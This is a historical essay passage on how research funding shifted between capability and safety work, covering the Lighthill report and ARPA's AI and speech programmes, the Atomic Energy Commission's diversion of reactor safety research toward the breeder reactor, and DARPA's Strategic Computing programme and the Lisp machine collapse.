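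Lighthill was right that general-purpose machine intelligence would not arrive in the twentieth century. That was a good reason to distrust anyone who promised it by 1980, but a weaker reason to stop basic research, which may take more than 25 years to produce useful results.

### Whether the report caused the British cuts

Historians and AI researchers have often treated the report as a major cause of the slowdown in British AI. Agar used Lighthill's papers to re-examine the report's origins. He argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so a field of general-purpose programs was unlikely to impress him. Agar also shows that the council steered the supposedly independent review from the start. The Royal Society (2025) accepts this point and mentions the council's concerns about cost.

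If the council already had doubts, the report partly justified a change that some of its officials wanted. But the council's own review of computing had marked machine intelligence for more support. According to *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, nobody referred Lighthill's report to the council's governing body, which formally remained committed to the more favourable review. This suggests that the council was divided and that Lighthill helped the sceptics. Even without formal adoption, the report led to what its online edition's editors describe as a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council, lasting almost a decade.

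In 1974 the University of Edinburgh reorganised AI, creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer and a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit for Michie. Longuet-Higgins left the same year. As well as money problems, the Edinburgh group had enemies in other departments because of its publicity and light teaching load, according to an earlier study quoted by Agar. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by moving Michie "to the sidelines", but by 1979 the new department had only four academic staff.

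Support returned in the same year. Needham, who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a report recommending a significant upgrade to Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The council's successor held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a subject that became part of the Alvey programme, a large government investment in computing. The new name omitted "artificial intelligence" and emphasised stored knowledge, which Lighthill had identified as the ingredient of successful programs. The change was partly relabelling, since AI research had continued in the meantime, but the programme also brought new money.

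### ARPA's rules and its speech programme

ARPA had promised the Pentagon practical benefits from AI. In 1964 Licklider, its first head of computing, argued that AI was a key to better military command-and-control systems. In practice, the freedom ARPA gave its leading centres lasted 10 to 15 years, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

Congress began to change this in 1969, during the Vietnam War, when it passed the Mansfield Amendment in response to public concern about the military's influence over academic science. The amendment's test was "direct and apparent" usefulness to a specific military function, so even a successful project could lose support if its sponsor could not explain its military use.

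Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, was already giving AI its own budget line, which invited more scrutiny. Lighthill's report in Britain then led the Pentagon to set up a panel on ARPA's AI programme. The panel, which included leading AI researchers, raised some of the same questions as the report. ARPA moved money out of robotics and into research tied to military missions. This hurt Stanford Research Institute, where engineers had given up perceptrons for an ARPA-funded robot only a few years earlier.

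Accounts differ on the size of the American cuts. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, remembered ARPA cutting contracts worth $2 million a year "to almost nothing". The National Research Council concluded that funding for Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, though ARPA wanted more reports and more tangible results. Both could be right if some contracts collapsed while others grew. Neither account is conclusive, because Moravec was speaking from memory and the council's historians used few original records.

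ARPA still made large bets under the new rules. In 1971 Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five. By comparison, MIT's Project MAC, a large ARPA-supported computing project, had devoted about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget to AI.

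Roberts wanted a computer with a 10,000-word vocabulary that could understand continuous speech from anyone. His advisers, including Licklider and Newell, recommended an easier target: a 1,000-word vocabulary on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Five main groups took part. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY, and the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated a third. Two other groups had built a fourth together, but nobody tested it.

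HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. The National Research Council cannot be more definite because ARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed beforehand on how to test the systems. The test rules can decide the result, because a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary has a much easier job if only ten words can come next at each point in a sentence. Some researchers and ARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and ARPA ended it without paying for the second five years.

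### Where the money and the people went

ALPAC criticised machine translation because its results were disappointing. The speech programme ended for the same reason, although people disagreed about whether its results were disappointing. The British cuts were a response to both disappointing results and worries about cost. The Mansfield Amendment changed the funding rules. ARPA's retreat from robotics is the hardest to classify, because the demand for military relevance and the doubts about results came within a few years of each other and were both reasons to withdraw.

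The ALPAC and Lighthill reports cast doubt on particular lines of work, whereas the Mansfield Amendment applied to basic research in every subject. The amendment changed the kind of AI research ARPA funded more than the amount it spent, and open-ended research lost ground to applied work. The National Research Council found that the emphasis on military relevance in the late 1970s and 1980s eventually brought AI more money.

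Some of the beneficiaries were programs that contained expert knowledge of a narrow subject. Their model was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, which Lighthill had praised. It began with a NASA grant and later received ARPA money. By the late 1970s such "expert systems" were fashionable in AI, and researchers who had once sought general principles of reasoning could present their work as a tool for doctors or engineers.

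Speech research moved to companies. James and Janet Baker had joined Carnegie Mellon's part of the speech programme as students there. Most groups tried to give the computer rules of English and information about the speaker. The Bakers used statistics instead, such as the probability that one word follows another, and their system soon outperformed its rivals. They joined IBM in 1975, left for another company in 1979, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982.

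ARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, after a gap of about eight years. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance and repeated them every year. Successful methods spread quickly between groups, though critics thought the common tests discouraged unusual approaches. Dragon won the first of several ARPA contracts in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, more than twice what Roberts had asked for in 1971.

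## Reactor safety research against the breeder reactor, 1965 to 1975

From late 1964, Milton Shaw ran the division of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that was developing a new kind of reactor, the fast breeder. The same division's budget also paid for safety research into whether existing reactors would survive an accident. When money ran short, Shaw decided whether the capability programme or the safety programme got it. In contrast, neural networks and symbolic AI mostly had different sponsors, and ALPAC and Lighthill judged their fields from outside.

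Much of the evidence comes from *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work. Walker had full access to the agency's documents and was free to reach his own conclusions, several of which are unflattering to the AEC.

### Two reactors and a cooling problem

American utilities were buying light-water reactors, in which uranium atoms split (fission) inside tens of thousands of thin fuel rods. Ordinary water flows between the rods, carrying away the heat and sustaining the chain reaction by slowing the neutrons. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops by itself. But the radioactive fragments of the split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. This heat is only a small percentage of the reactor's full power, though in a large reactor it is enough to melt the core.

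An emergency core cooling system sends fresh water to the core after such a break. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), it has to work within a minute or so. The cladding, the zirconium alloy casing around the fuel, normally stays at about 600°F. As it overheats, it can swell and block the channels between the fuel rods. Hot zirconium also reacts with steam, which produces more heat, gives off hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. The brittle cladding can shatter, and the core may then collapse into a mass that water cannot get through.

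The AEC had relied on distance from cities and on the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, to protect the public. Reactors then became larger. In 1963 a New Jersey utility announced a 515-megawatt plant, and within two years manufacturers were designing 1,000-megawatt plants. By late 1966 the AEC's experts doubted that the containment would hold if such a large core melted. Safety now depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a real accident or a realistic simulation. In October 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that a meltdown could breach the containment. The AEC published the task force's report with a press release that did not indicate what the report contained.

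The breeder was meant to solve a different problem, the limited supply of reactor fuel. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that light-water reactors mainly burn. A breeder turns the common kind, uranium-238, into plutonium, which is also a fuel. Each fission of plutonium by a fast neutron releases about three neutrons on average. One has to cause the next fission, and some are lost. If uranium-238 absorbs more than one of the rest, the reactor makes more fuel than it uses. Water would slow the neutrons too much, so engineers cool the core with liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

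The AEC expected uranium to run short and at first planned for 400 commercial breeders by 2000, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *A Look at the Present Status of the Breeder Reactor Program* (1975). In June 1971 President Nixon called the breeder the country's best hope for clean, economical energy. Engineers had shown only modest results by then. The small Fermi breeder near Detroit first supplied electricity in August 1966. That October two of its 103 fuel assemblies partly melted because pieces of zirconium, installed as a safety measure, had come loose and blocked the flow of sodium coolant. The AEC's estimate of the cost of bringing breeders to market rose from $3.9 billion in 1969 to $10.7 billion in 1974.

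### Who controlled the money

Congress had given the AEC the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Its regulatory staff, under Harold Price, needed test results to review applications to build and run reactors. But they had no research budget, as Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024) points out, so they had to ask Shaw's Division of Reactor Development and Technology for tests, much as safety teams in AI companies have had to ask for computing power. Contractors did the experiments, mainly at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts, could recommend research but could not order it.

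Federal funding for energy research in these years, including equipment and construction, shows the breeder's growing weight:

| Fiscal year | Breeder ($ million) | Other civilian fission ($ million) | All energy research ($ million) | Breeder's share of all energy research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 132.5 | 144.6 | 361.0 | 37% |
| 1970 | 144.3 | 109.1 | 363.2 | 40% |
| 1971 | 167.9 | 97.7 | 405.2 | 41% |
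| 1972 | 237.4 | 90.7 | 524.7 | 45% |
| 1973 | 261.5 | 94.8 | 621.6 | 42% |

For fiscal 1974, *A Matter of Breeding* in Resources puts the breeder's share at roughly half of a total just under $1 billion. The jump from 1973 is so large that the 1974 figure probably counts more projects as breeder work than the 1973 figure does.

Light-water safety research received much less money than the breeder, and its funding fell even before adjusting for inflation. Walker reports that the AEC spent more than $30 million a year on it in the mid-1960s and about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. For every dollar spent on light-water safety, the breeder got nearly six in 1969 and more than seven in 1971.

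Two decisions caused the fall. The Bureau of the Budget, seeking savings to offset the Vietnam War and new social programmes, refused the increases that the AEC wanted for safety research, though it did not insist on cuts. The AEC's commissioners and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, wanted the breeder quickly, and the breeder had safety questions of its own, so Shaw moved money within the safety budget from light-water research to breeder research. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970, while light-water research lost at least that much compared with the mid-1960s.

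This meets a strict definition of crowding out, because one official took money from one programme to fund the other. But the money that Walker traces went to safety research on breeders, which the AEC hoped to have in the 1980s, and not to building them. Total spending on reactor safety therefore fell much less than spending on safety research for the reactors that utilities were already building.

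Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, made a more serious accusation in a series of articles in 1972. According to Primack and von Hippel's summary, he said that Shaw's office had used money authorised for light-water safety studies to develop the breeder. Gillette calculated that from 1965 to 1968 the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million, 8.5% of what Congress had appropriated for reactor safety research. That implies appropriations of about $35 million a year, which fits Walker's figures. The $12 million is an upper limit on diversion because it includes unspent money. Idaho National Laboratory confirms that the AEC held back funds that Congress had appropriated for Idaho's main safety project, but says only that "some people thought" the money was stolen for the breeder.

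There is more evidence that safety researchers lost their jobs than that they moved to breeder work. Layoffs at Idaho continued into 1971. That spring the AEC's regulatory staff learned that eight of the twelve people supporting the main test project would be laid off within months unless more money arrived. In the minutes of ACRS's *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (1971), Andrew Pressesky, Shaw's deputy for safety, explained that even with extra money, it would take time to increase the staff at Idaho.

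According to the same minutes, Pressesky told the committee that Shaw's division did not feel obliged to maintain a "sufficient" programme of safety research. He wanted the government to spend less on light-water safety and industry to spend more. Less than $1 million a year was going to direct support of the regulatory staff, and the committee set up to coordinate the two sides had not met for a year.

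### Shaw's case

Shaw had trained under Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US Navy's nuclear fleet. Shaw had also led the work on the first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. He believed in preventing accidents through sound parts, strict procedures and backup systems.

Shaw's first years at the AEC gave him reason to insist on good engineering. While preparing a new test reactor at Idaho, workers over-pressurised a large coolant pipe and ruined it, which cost millions of dollars and caused a year's delay. When operators later tried to start the reactor, they found all sixteen drive units for the control cylinders installed backwards. Commercial plants were also developing small leaks from bad welds and poor design. Shaw pointed out that a nuclear plant needed as many as 5,000 engineering standards, but professional bodies had written only about 100 specifically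 for reactors. He thought it was a waste of money to study how fuel would melt if good engineering could keep that from ever happening.

Shaw also had an economic argument. Utilities ordered about a hundred nuclear plants between 1965 and 1970, all of them water-cooled. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *And the Idaho Boost*, Shaw and his allies concluded that "the torch had passed to industry" and that federal research should move to the next technology. The coal industry had long complained about subsidies for nuclear power, and the Bureau of the Budget asked why the AEC needed more safety research on reactors that it was already licensing as safe. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer, 2015) adds that Shippingport and the naval reactors had run for a decade without serious trouble, which made it easy to believe that engineers had mastered the safety problems.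 Rofer, a chemist who does not admire Shaw, worked in the Los Alamos reactor division that closed as a result of his changes.

Much of this was reasonable, since a profitable industry should pay to show that its products are safe, and an experiment with faulty parts can mislead. But the reactor manufacturers did not want to pay, because they considered their designs safe enough and most of the AEC's research unnecessary. They did not agree to contribute until February 1971, and then only if the utilities did too. Under the proposal, industry would contribute about $5 million a year, but in May the manufacturers were still insisting on approval from the Justice Department. Shaw had cut the government's spending about three years before anyone had a plan to replace it.

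Industry would also have funded different research. A participant in the May 1971 meeting pointed out that researchers had discovered the danger of brittle cladding in a programme where they could follow their own interests, not in one sponsored by industry.

Quality control had a limit too. It can ensure that a pump starts when it should, but it can't show whether the water will reach the core against a rush of escaping steam. Most of the answers to that physics question came from computer models.

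### The tests that were late and the tests that failed

The AEC's main experiment was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a 50-megawatt reactor at Idaho. The original 1963 plan was for the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, to break a coolant pipe, withhold the emergency water, let the core melt and measure what escaped. Construction began in October 1964, and Phillips expected to run the test in the winter of 1968.

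The project had trouble from the start. Commercial plants switched from steel to zirconium cladding, so in 1965 the designers had to change LOFT's fuel and redo the safety studies. Shaw then stopped work when about 10% was complete so that he could impose his quality standards. In 1967 the AEC changed the purpose of the experiment from watching a meltdown to testing emergency cooling, and the redesign nearly halted construction for two years. By early 1970 the division did not expect to run the final tests before late 1974.

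Phillips argued in 1968 that LOFT did not need the same standards as a commercial plant, since its purpose was to have an accident. Shaw refused to relax the standards. He blamed Phillips for poor management and for failing to recruit good engineers, and another company took over most of the work. Walker thinks tight budgets were perhaps not the main cause of LOFT's delays. They more clearly damaged other research, because LOFT's allocation rose slowly while its costs climbed, and the AEC suspended or ended several smaller experiments as a result.

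In November and December 1970, Idaho researchers ran four small tests known as semiscale. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. The researchers reported "little or no cooling".

The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a commercial plant, and it had one coolant loop instead of two to four, so the water had fewer routes to the core. Emergency cooling might therefore still work in a real reactor, but the failure showed that the computer models could not predict what would happen even in a simple apparatus, and the AEC was using such models to license reactors.

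Early in 1971, Oak Ridge also found that fuel rod cladding could swell by more than 100%, although industry experiments had indicated a maximum of 60%. In the Oak Ridge tests, cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F, although manufacturers claimed it would hold together up to 2,700°F. The AEC ended funding for these experiments in June 1971. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" after a loss of coolant.

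The AEC tried to keep the semiscale results quiet, but the *Washington Post* reported them on its front page on 26 May 1971. The AEC's leaders suddenly wanted more safety research. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called the budget office, which reluctantly offered $2 million. George Kavanagh, the official above Shaw, thought the programme needed another $30 million or $40 million. He told Congress that if the situation had been better, "we might not have been allowed to come up here asking for money".

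The history of reactor safety research fits the idea that safety funding increases late, after a scare. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had been urging more research since 1966, but the budget fell. The partial meltdown at the Fermi plant in October 1966 did not reverse the decline, perhaps because the plant was a breeder, very different from the reactors that utilities were ordering. Spending began to recover only after an embarrassing experiment became public.

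### Dissent in the laboratories

In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling. After a loss of coolant, the fuel cladding had to stay below 2,300°F, and no more than 1% of it could react with water or steam. Designers had to assume that any emergency water injected while the coolant was still rushing out would be lost, as had happened in the semiscale tests. The rules meant small cuts in power at a few plants. The AEC wrote them in a hurry, partly because the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on slow licensing, and partly because it needed to reassure the boards that decided on individual plants.

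The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the rules as inadequate. Its leaders on this issue were Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties. When they visited Oak Ridge in November 1971, they were surprised to find that the AEC's own experts largely agreed with them.

The disagreement became public in hearings that opened in January 1972. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, senior members of the regulatory staff, testified that the computer models were not good enough to use in licensing reactors. Colmar called the interim rules "a triumph of hope over reason". Philip Rittenhouse, who had worked on the Oak Ridge fuel rod tests, read out the names of 28 colleagues who he believed shared his doubts. Curtis Haire, the manager of nuclear safety at Idaho, testified that Shaw's office had made his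 laboratory remove almost all discussion of what the semiscale failure meant for real reactors. Shaw more or less accepted the word "censoring", and defended the practice as keeping speculation out of official reports.

Shaw was a poor witness. He said that the rules were sound and no important data were missing, but he could not name any document he had consulted for his testimony. Ford asked him for the basic experimental source on how water cools a core as it refills, and Shaw dismissed this as a detail. Ford then named the source, an experimental programme, and Shaw replied that he thought he had started it.

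This resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough, because Shaw was surer of the data than the researchers who produced them. However, the experts' doubts had limits. At the May 1971 meeting, Rosen considered it an acceptable risk to keep reactors running until LOFT produced results. He and Colmar objected mainly to treating unproven models as settled.

Several dissenters suffered professionally for speaking out. Rosen lost his post in January 1972 and was given an advisory one, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire's employer moved him to another job after he testified, but denied that this was a reprisal. Primack and von Hippel cite a member of Alvin Weinberg's staff, who said that Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, could protect staff whom Shaw disliked only by transferring them to parts of the laboratory that Shaw did not fund. Shaw's control of the budget therefore affected both what safety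 researchers could study and what they could say.

The hearings had little effect on licensing. In autumn 1972, before the hearings ended, the AEC told local boards to disregard the emergency cooling question and proceed with seventeen new plants. The final rules of December 1973 were only slightly stricter than the interim ones. Kendall concluded that the AEC had used the national hearings mainly to keep emergency cooling out of local hearings.

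### Taking safety research away from the breeder division

In May 1972 Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee proposed separating safety research from Shaw's division. The Joint Committee rejected the idea, and James Schlesinger, who had succeeded Seaborg as chairman of the AEC, supported Shaw. Schlesinger left in January 1973. His successor, the marine biologist Dixy Lee Ray, pushed through much the same plan that May. She put safety research under Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the ACRS, and left Shaw in charge of the breeder. The trade press reported that researchers at Idaho were "dancing in the streets". Shaw resigned a few weeks later.

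The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. It moved development work to the new Energy Research and Development Administration, which kept the breeder as its highest priority, and licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC had its own Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, so licensing officials could, for the first time, commission the experiments they needed. Rofer calls the cuts in safety research the final straw that led to the break-up, though critics had complained for years that the AEC was both promoting and regulating the nuclear industry.

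It is harder to show that separation raised the budget. Rofer writes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no funding for safety research, which is wrong. The NRC describes the programme that its research office ran between 1978 and 1980 as large, but a comparison with the $23 million a year of Shaw's time requires a figure. A fair comparison would also have to allow for the high inflation of the 1970s, the cost of LOFT, and the money that the AEC had begun to recover in 1971, while Shaw was still in charge. Public alarm, a new chairman and a new structure all came within about three years, so no budget series could easily isolate the effect of the new structure.

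The case for separation is therefore that after May 1973 the head of the breeder programme could no longer edit the reports of light-water safety research, move its staff or cut its budget to pay for his own work. Earlier separation would have prevented the transfers of the late 1960s. It would not have stopped the Bureau of the Budget from refusing an increase, because those who set the total can still limit a ring-fenced budget. Separation also did not recover the time already lost, and LOFT did not run its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core until December 1978, about ten years after the original date.

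Three months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant and partly melted. Rofer argues that if Shaw had not curtailed the research, engineers might have made changes in time to prevent the accident. The delay did leave them knowing less about such accidents. But the AEC's tests had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe, whereas at Three Mile Island the water escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation turned down the emergency cooling. Industry representatives had complained in the late 1960s that the pipe rupture was an unrealistic accident to study, and they were partly right.

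## The Strategic Computing programme, 1983 to 1993

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines for the armed forces. Its plan had no category for research on the machines' safety, whereas light-water safety research had a budget that a rival programme could take money from. The competition within Strategic Computing was between kinds of capability research, with finished products competing against basic research and AI software against faster computers.

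*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of the programme. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before it was finished, because a director feared that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman interviewed most of the leading officials and saw more documents than an outsider could have, but never got full access to DARPA's files.

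### The Japanese threat and three promises

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, which would spend $500 million over ten years on new computers and AI software. Edward Feigenbaum, whose work on expert systems had partly inspired the project, called for more international cooperation at the conference in Tokyo. According to Garvey, he then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project. In their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan meant to dominate world industry through computing, and that the United States needed a large project of its own. Garvey objects that the Japanese project consisted of basic research and included no plans for commercial products.

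Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a big increase in computer research, and the agency's director, Robert Cooper, sold the idea to Congress. Both men had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction, but Cooper still presented them as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman. This argument worked so well that in April 1983 a senior congressional aide, Anthony Battista, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan and urged it to spend substantially more than the $50 million it was requesting for the first year.

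The AI researcher Joseph Weizenbaum doubted the threat, pointing out in 1983 that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had in 1958 described much the same abilities as nearly within reach.

Congress and the Pentagon also wanted to know what the money would buy, so Cooper insisted on naming a product for each armed service. The Army would get a vehicle that could scout enemy territory without a driver. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", a computer that would monitor the aircraft and advise on tactics. The Navy would get a battle management system to estimate what the enemy was doing, suggest responses and simulate their results. Kahn did not mind producing useful things, but he objected to specifying them in advance, which he compared to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find.

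### A pyramid and a timetable

DARPA's plan of October 1983 arranged the work as a pyramid. Shared services such as networks and chip manufacturing formed the bottom layer. Research on microelectronics came next, followed by research on computer architectures, especially parallel computers, in which many processors work on one problem at once. The layer above was AI software for vision, speech, language and expert systems. The three military applications sat on top of this "technology base".

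Kahn expected progress to start in the lower layers of the pyramid and make new applications possible. Cooper wanted the needs of the applications to guide the research. For example, a vehicle that drives at a given speed has to interpret images at a certain rate, which determines how fast its computer must be and therefore what chips it needs. The plan accommodated both views by including a timetable of milestones alongside the pyramid.

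Either approach could have worked if the layers had been ready in the right order. But DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research that would supply them, and for the land vehicle it started the research later. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company building the vehicle, had to demonstrate it in May 1985. DARPA's vision researchers began receiving contracts that January, and some did not get theirs until 1986. The company therefore bought most of its components off the shelf.

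### Planned and actual spending

The plan called for about $600 million in the first five years. The table compares this amount with Roland and Shiman's figures, which are mostly allocations, and with the amounts implied by the National Research Council's tables, which give federal AI funding with and without Strategic Computing.

| Fiscal year | Planned ($ million) | Roland and Shiman ($ million) | Implied by National Research Council ($ million) |
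|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 50 | No figure | 49 |
| 1985 | 95 | 68 | 63 |
| 1986 | 150 | 116 | 116 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 | 92 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 | 115 |

The programme's largest allocation was in 1988, and by 1990 the annual allocation had fallen below $100 million. Total spending over the decade was just over $1 billion, which implies that roughly half was spent after 1988.

The 1985 shortfall arose mainly because DARPA transferred some projects to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1986 Congress imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the deficit. Reagan exempted missile defence and military personnel, so the rest of the Pentagon had to absorb their share of the cuts. DARPA's leaders also had other priorities. In 1987 they spent $100 million on a proposed aircraft that would fly at the edge of space, about as much as they spent on all of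 Strategic Computing.

The National Research Council's figures also show that federal funding for basic AI research rose from $44 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988, while its share of total AI research funding fell from 42% to 31%. Part of this drop is a labelling effect, because the government classified all of Strategic Computing as applied research. The totals also overstate spending on AI. The 1986 total includes the programme's entire $116 million, although only about $20 million went to its AI software research. Much of the rest paid for computers, chips and the applications.

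### The land vehicle

The vehicle that Martin Marietta built was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high, with a camera on top. In the first version, its software followed a road in four steps:

1. Find the edges of the road in the camera image.
2. Calculate a line of points along the middle of the road.
3. Compare these points with the previous set, and reject them if they differ too much.
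4. Plot a course through the points and correct the steering to match.

In the first demonstration the vehicle had to cover about a kilometre of nearly straight, paved road, and could drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance. It travelled 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h, and used its vision for 870 metres. DARPA said that this was a hundred times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle. The vehicle passed three more formal demonstrations, the last of them in November 1987. By then it had come this far towards the goals in the 1983 plan:

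| | Goal in the plan | Achieved by November 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | 20 km/h at most, 14 km/h on average, on a road |
| Terrain | 50 km across country | Roads, and some cross-country driving on the test site |
| Obstacles | See and avoid them on a scouting mission | Drove around plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |
| Computers | No more than 6 to 15 cubic feet | Racks of equipment with air conditioning |

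The plan's timetable ran until 1993, so the vehicle was not yet late, but passing demonstrations was bringing it little closer to the goal. How well its vision system worked depended on the light, the season and the state of the road. In autumn, the low sun glittered on pebbles in the tarmac and disrupted the software. One program calculated that the road had folded back underneath itself. Its replacement treated the ground as flat. The next program could handle hills but not bends, and a fourth could handle bends but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

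The schedule did not allow time for a general solution. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, engineers ran more than 400 tests. University researchers were supposed to try out their own software on the vehicle, but it was usually busy. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to get through the next demonstration. The applications were supposed to drive new research, but the company avoided it for fear of failing in public.

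DARPA dropped the milestones after the November 1987 demonstration and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on it. The Army did not object to the cancellation. It had never asked for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was so large, slow and white that it would be an easy target.

Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile persuaded DARPA to pay for a cheap converted van called Navlab. On early runs it moved at ten centimetres a second, but it had no public deadlines and its researchers could tolerate failures. The van kept improving after the showpiece vehicle had gone, and a successor that used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely passed over, later reached 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) on a highway. The comparison is uncontrolled, because the successor had better computers and highway driving is easier than crossing rough country.

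One of the other two applications, the Navy's system for monitoring its Pacific ships, was in routine use by 1987 and could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours. Naval staff had worked with the developers from the start and tested each version. The other, the pilot's associate, did well in a 1988 demonstration by a team led by Lockheed. DARPA then ordered the Air Force to turn it into a finished product using existing computers. The final version officially succeeded in 1992, but Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, considered it a failure. No such system had entered service by the end of the 1990s.

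### How AI lost out to parallel computing

The budget cuts initially hit computer architectures harder than AI software. During 1986 the architectures budget fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while the AI software budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million. Stephen Squires, who ran the architectures programme, cut other work to protect the construction of new machines. He also found a second sponsor in the missile defence office, which contributed $15 million in 1987 and a total of $209 million by 1992.

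The balance changed in late 1987, when Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. Schwartz thought a funder with limited money should act like a surfer watching for a promising wave, rather than a swimmer struggling towards a fixed destination. He believed that AI was possible in principle but lacked the necessary ideas, and he compared the existing approach to trying to row to the moon. He wanted to back parallel computing.

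Schwartz cut the office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and its spending on expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. He moved the money he took from AI and the applications into specialised chips, software for parallel computers and access to the new machines. This was crowding out in the strict sense, like Milton Shaw's transfers from light-water to breeder research.

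Disappointment with AI was also a cause. Schwartz's judgement is hard to assess because he knew parallel computing well but also had a stake in it, having helped to design a parallel computer and applied for Strategic Computing money to build it. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him measurements of their progress in speech, language and driving, he replied that he saw no new ideas. He had a point about expert systems, which John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, had also criticised as brittle because a small change in knowledge or practice could make them useless. But Schwartz gave more money to speech recognition and Navlab and began funding research on neural networks.

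Robert Simpson, who managed AI projects under Schwartz, opposed the cuts by listing more than eighty AI systems that were in use or existed as prototypes. He said the price of one bomber would pay for a decade of AI research. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who had supported the cuts, eventually restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

Parallel computing produced results that were easier to show. By 1988 the second version of the Connection Machine, a computer with about 65,000 simple processors, could sustain between two and ten billion calculations a second on large problems. Scientists and engineers wanted that speed for designing aircraft and modelling materials, so Squires no longer needed AI to justify parallel computing. He replaced machine intelligence in his plans with scientific "grand challenges" such as weather prediction. In the budget for 1992, the White House requested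 $638 million for high-performance computing across several agencies, $149 million more than the year before.

DARPA published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988 and let the programme lapse in June 1993. Many of the same machines and contractors continued under a new name, but with a different purpose and new money from Congress.

In May 1993 congressional auditors reported that DARPA had overemphasised hardware in the new field, while the software remained too primitive to make the machines useful. They also found that it had made no major purchases from competitors of its two favoured suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines. Squires lost his job that August, and Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, filed for bankruptcy a year later.

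### The collapse of the Lisp machine market

Private investors had followed DARPA into AI. Several new companies sold Lisp machines, expensive computers with hardware designed to run AI programs written in Lisp. The National Research Council describes this market as clearly tied to Strategic Computing. In an early draft of its plan, DARPA had promised to make such machines ten times faster by 1986.

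The market collapsed in the late 1980s because customers switched to cheaper general-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems. These workstations improved quickly, and software companies adapted their tools for building expert systems to run on them. Doubts about expert systems also discouraged buyers.

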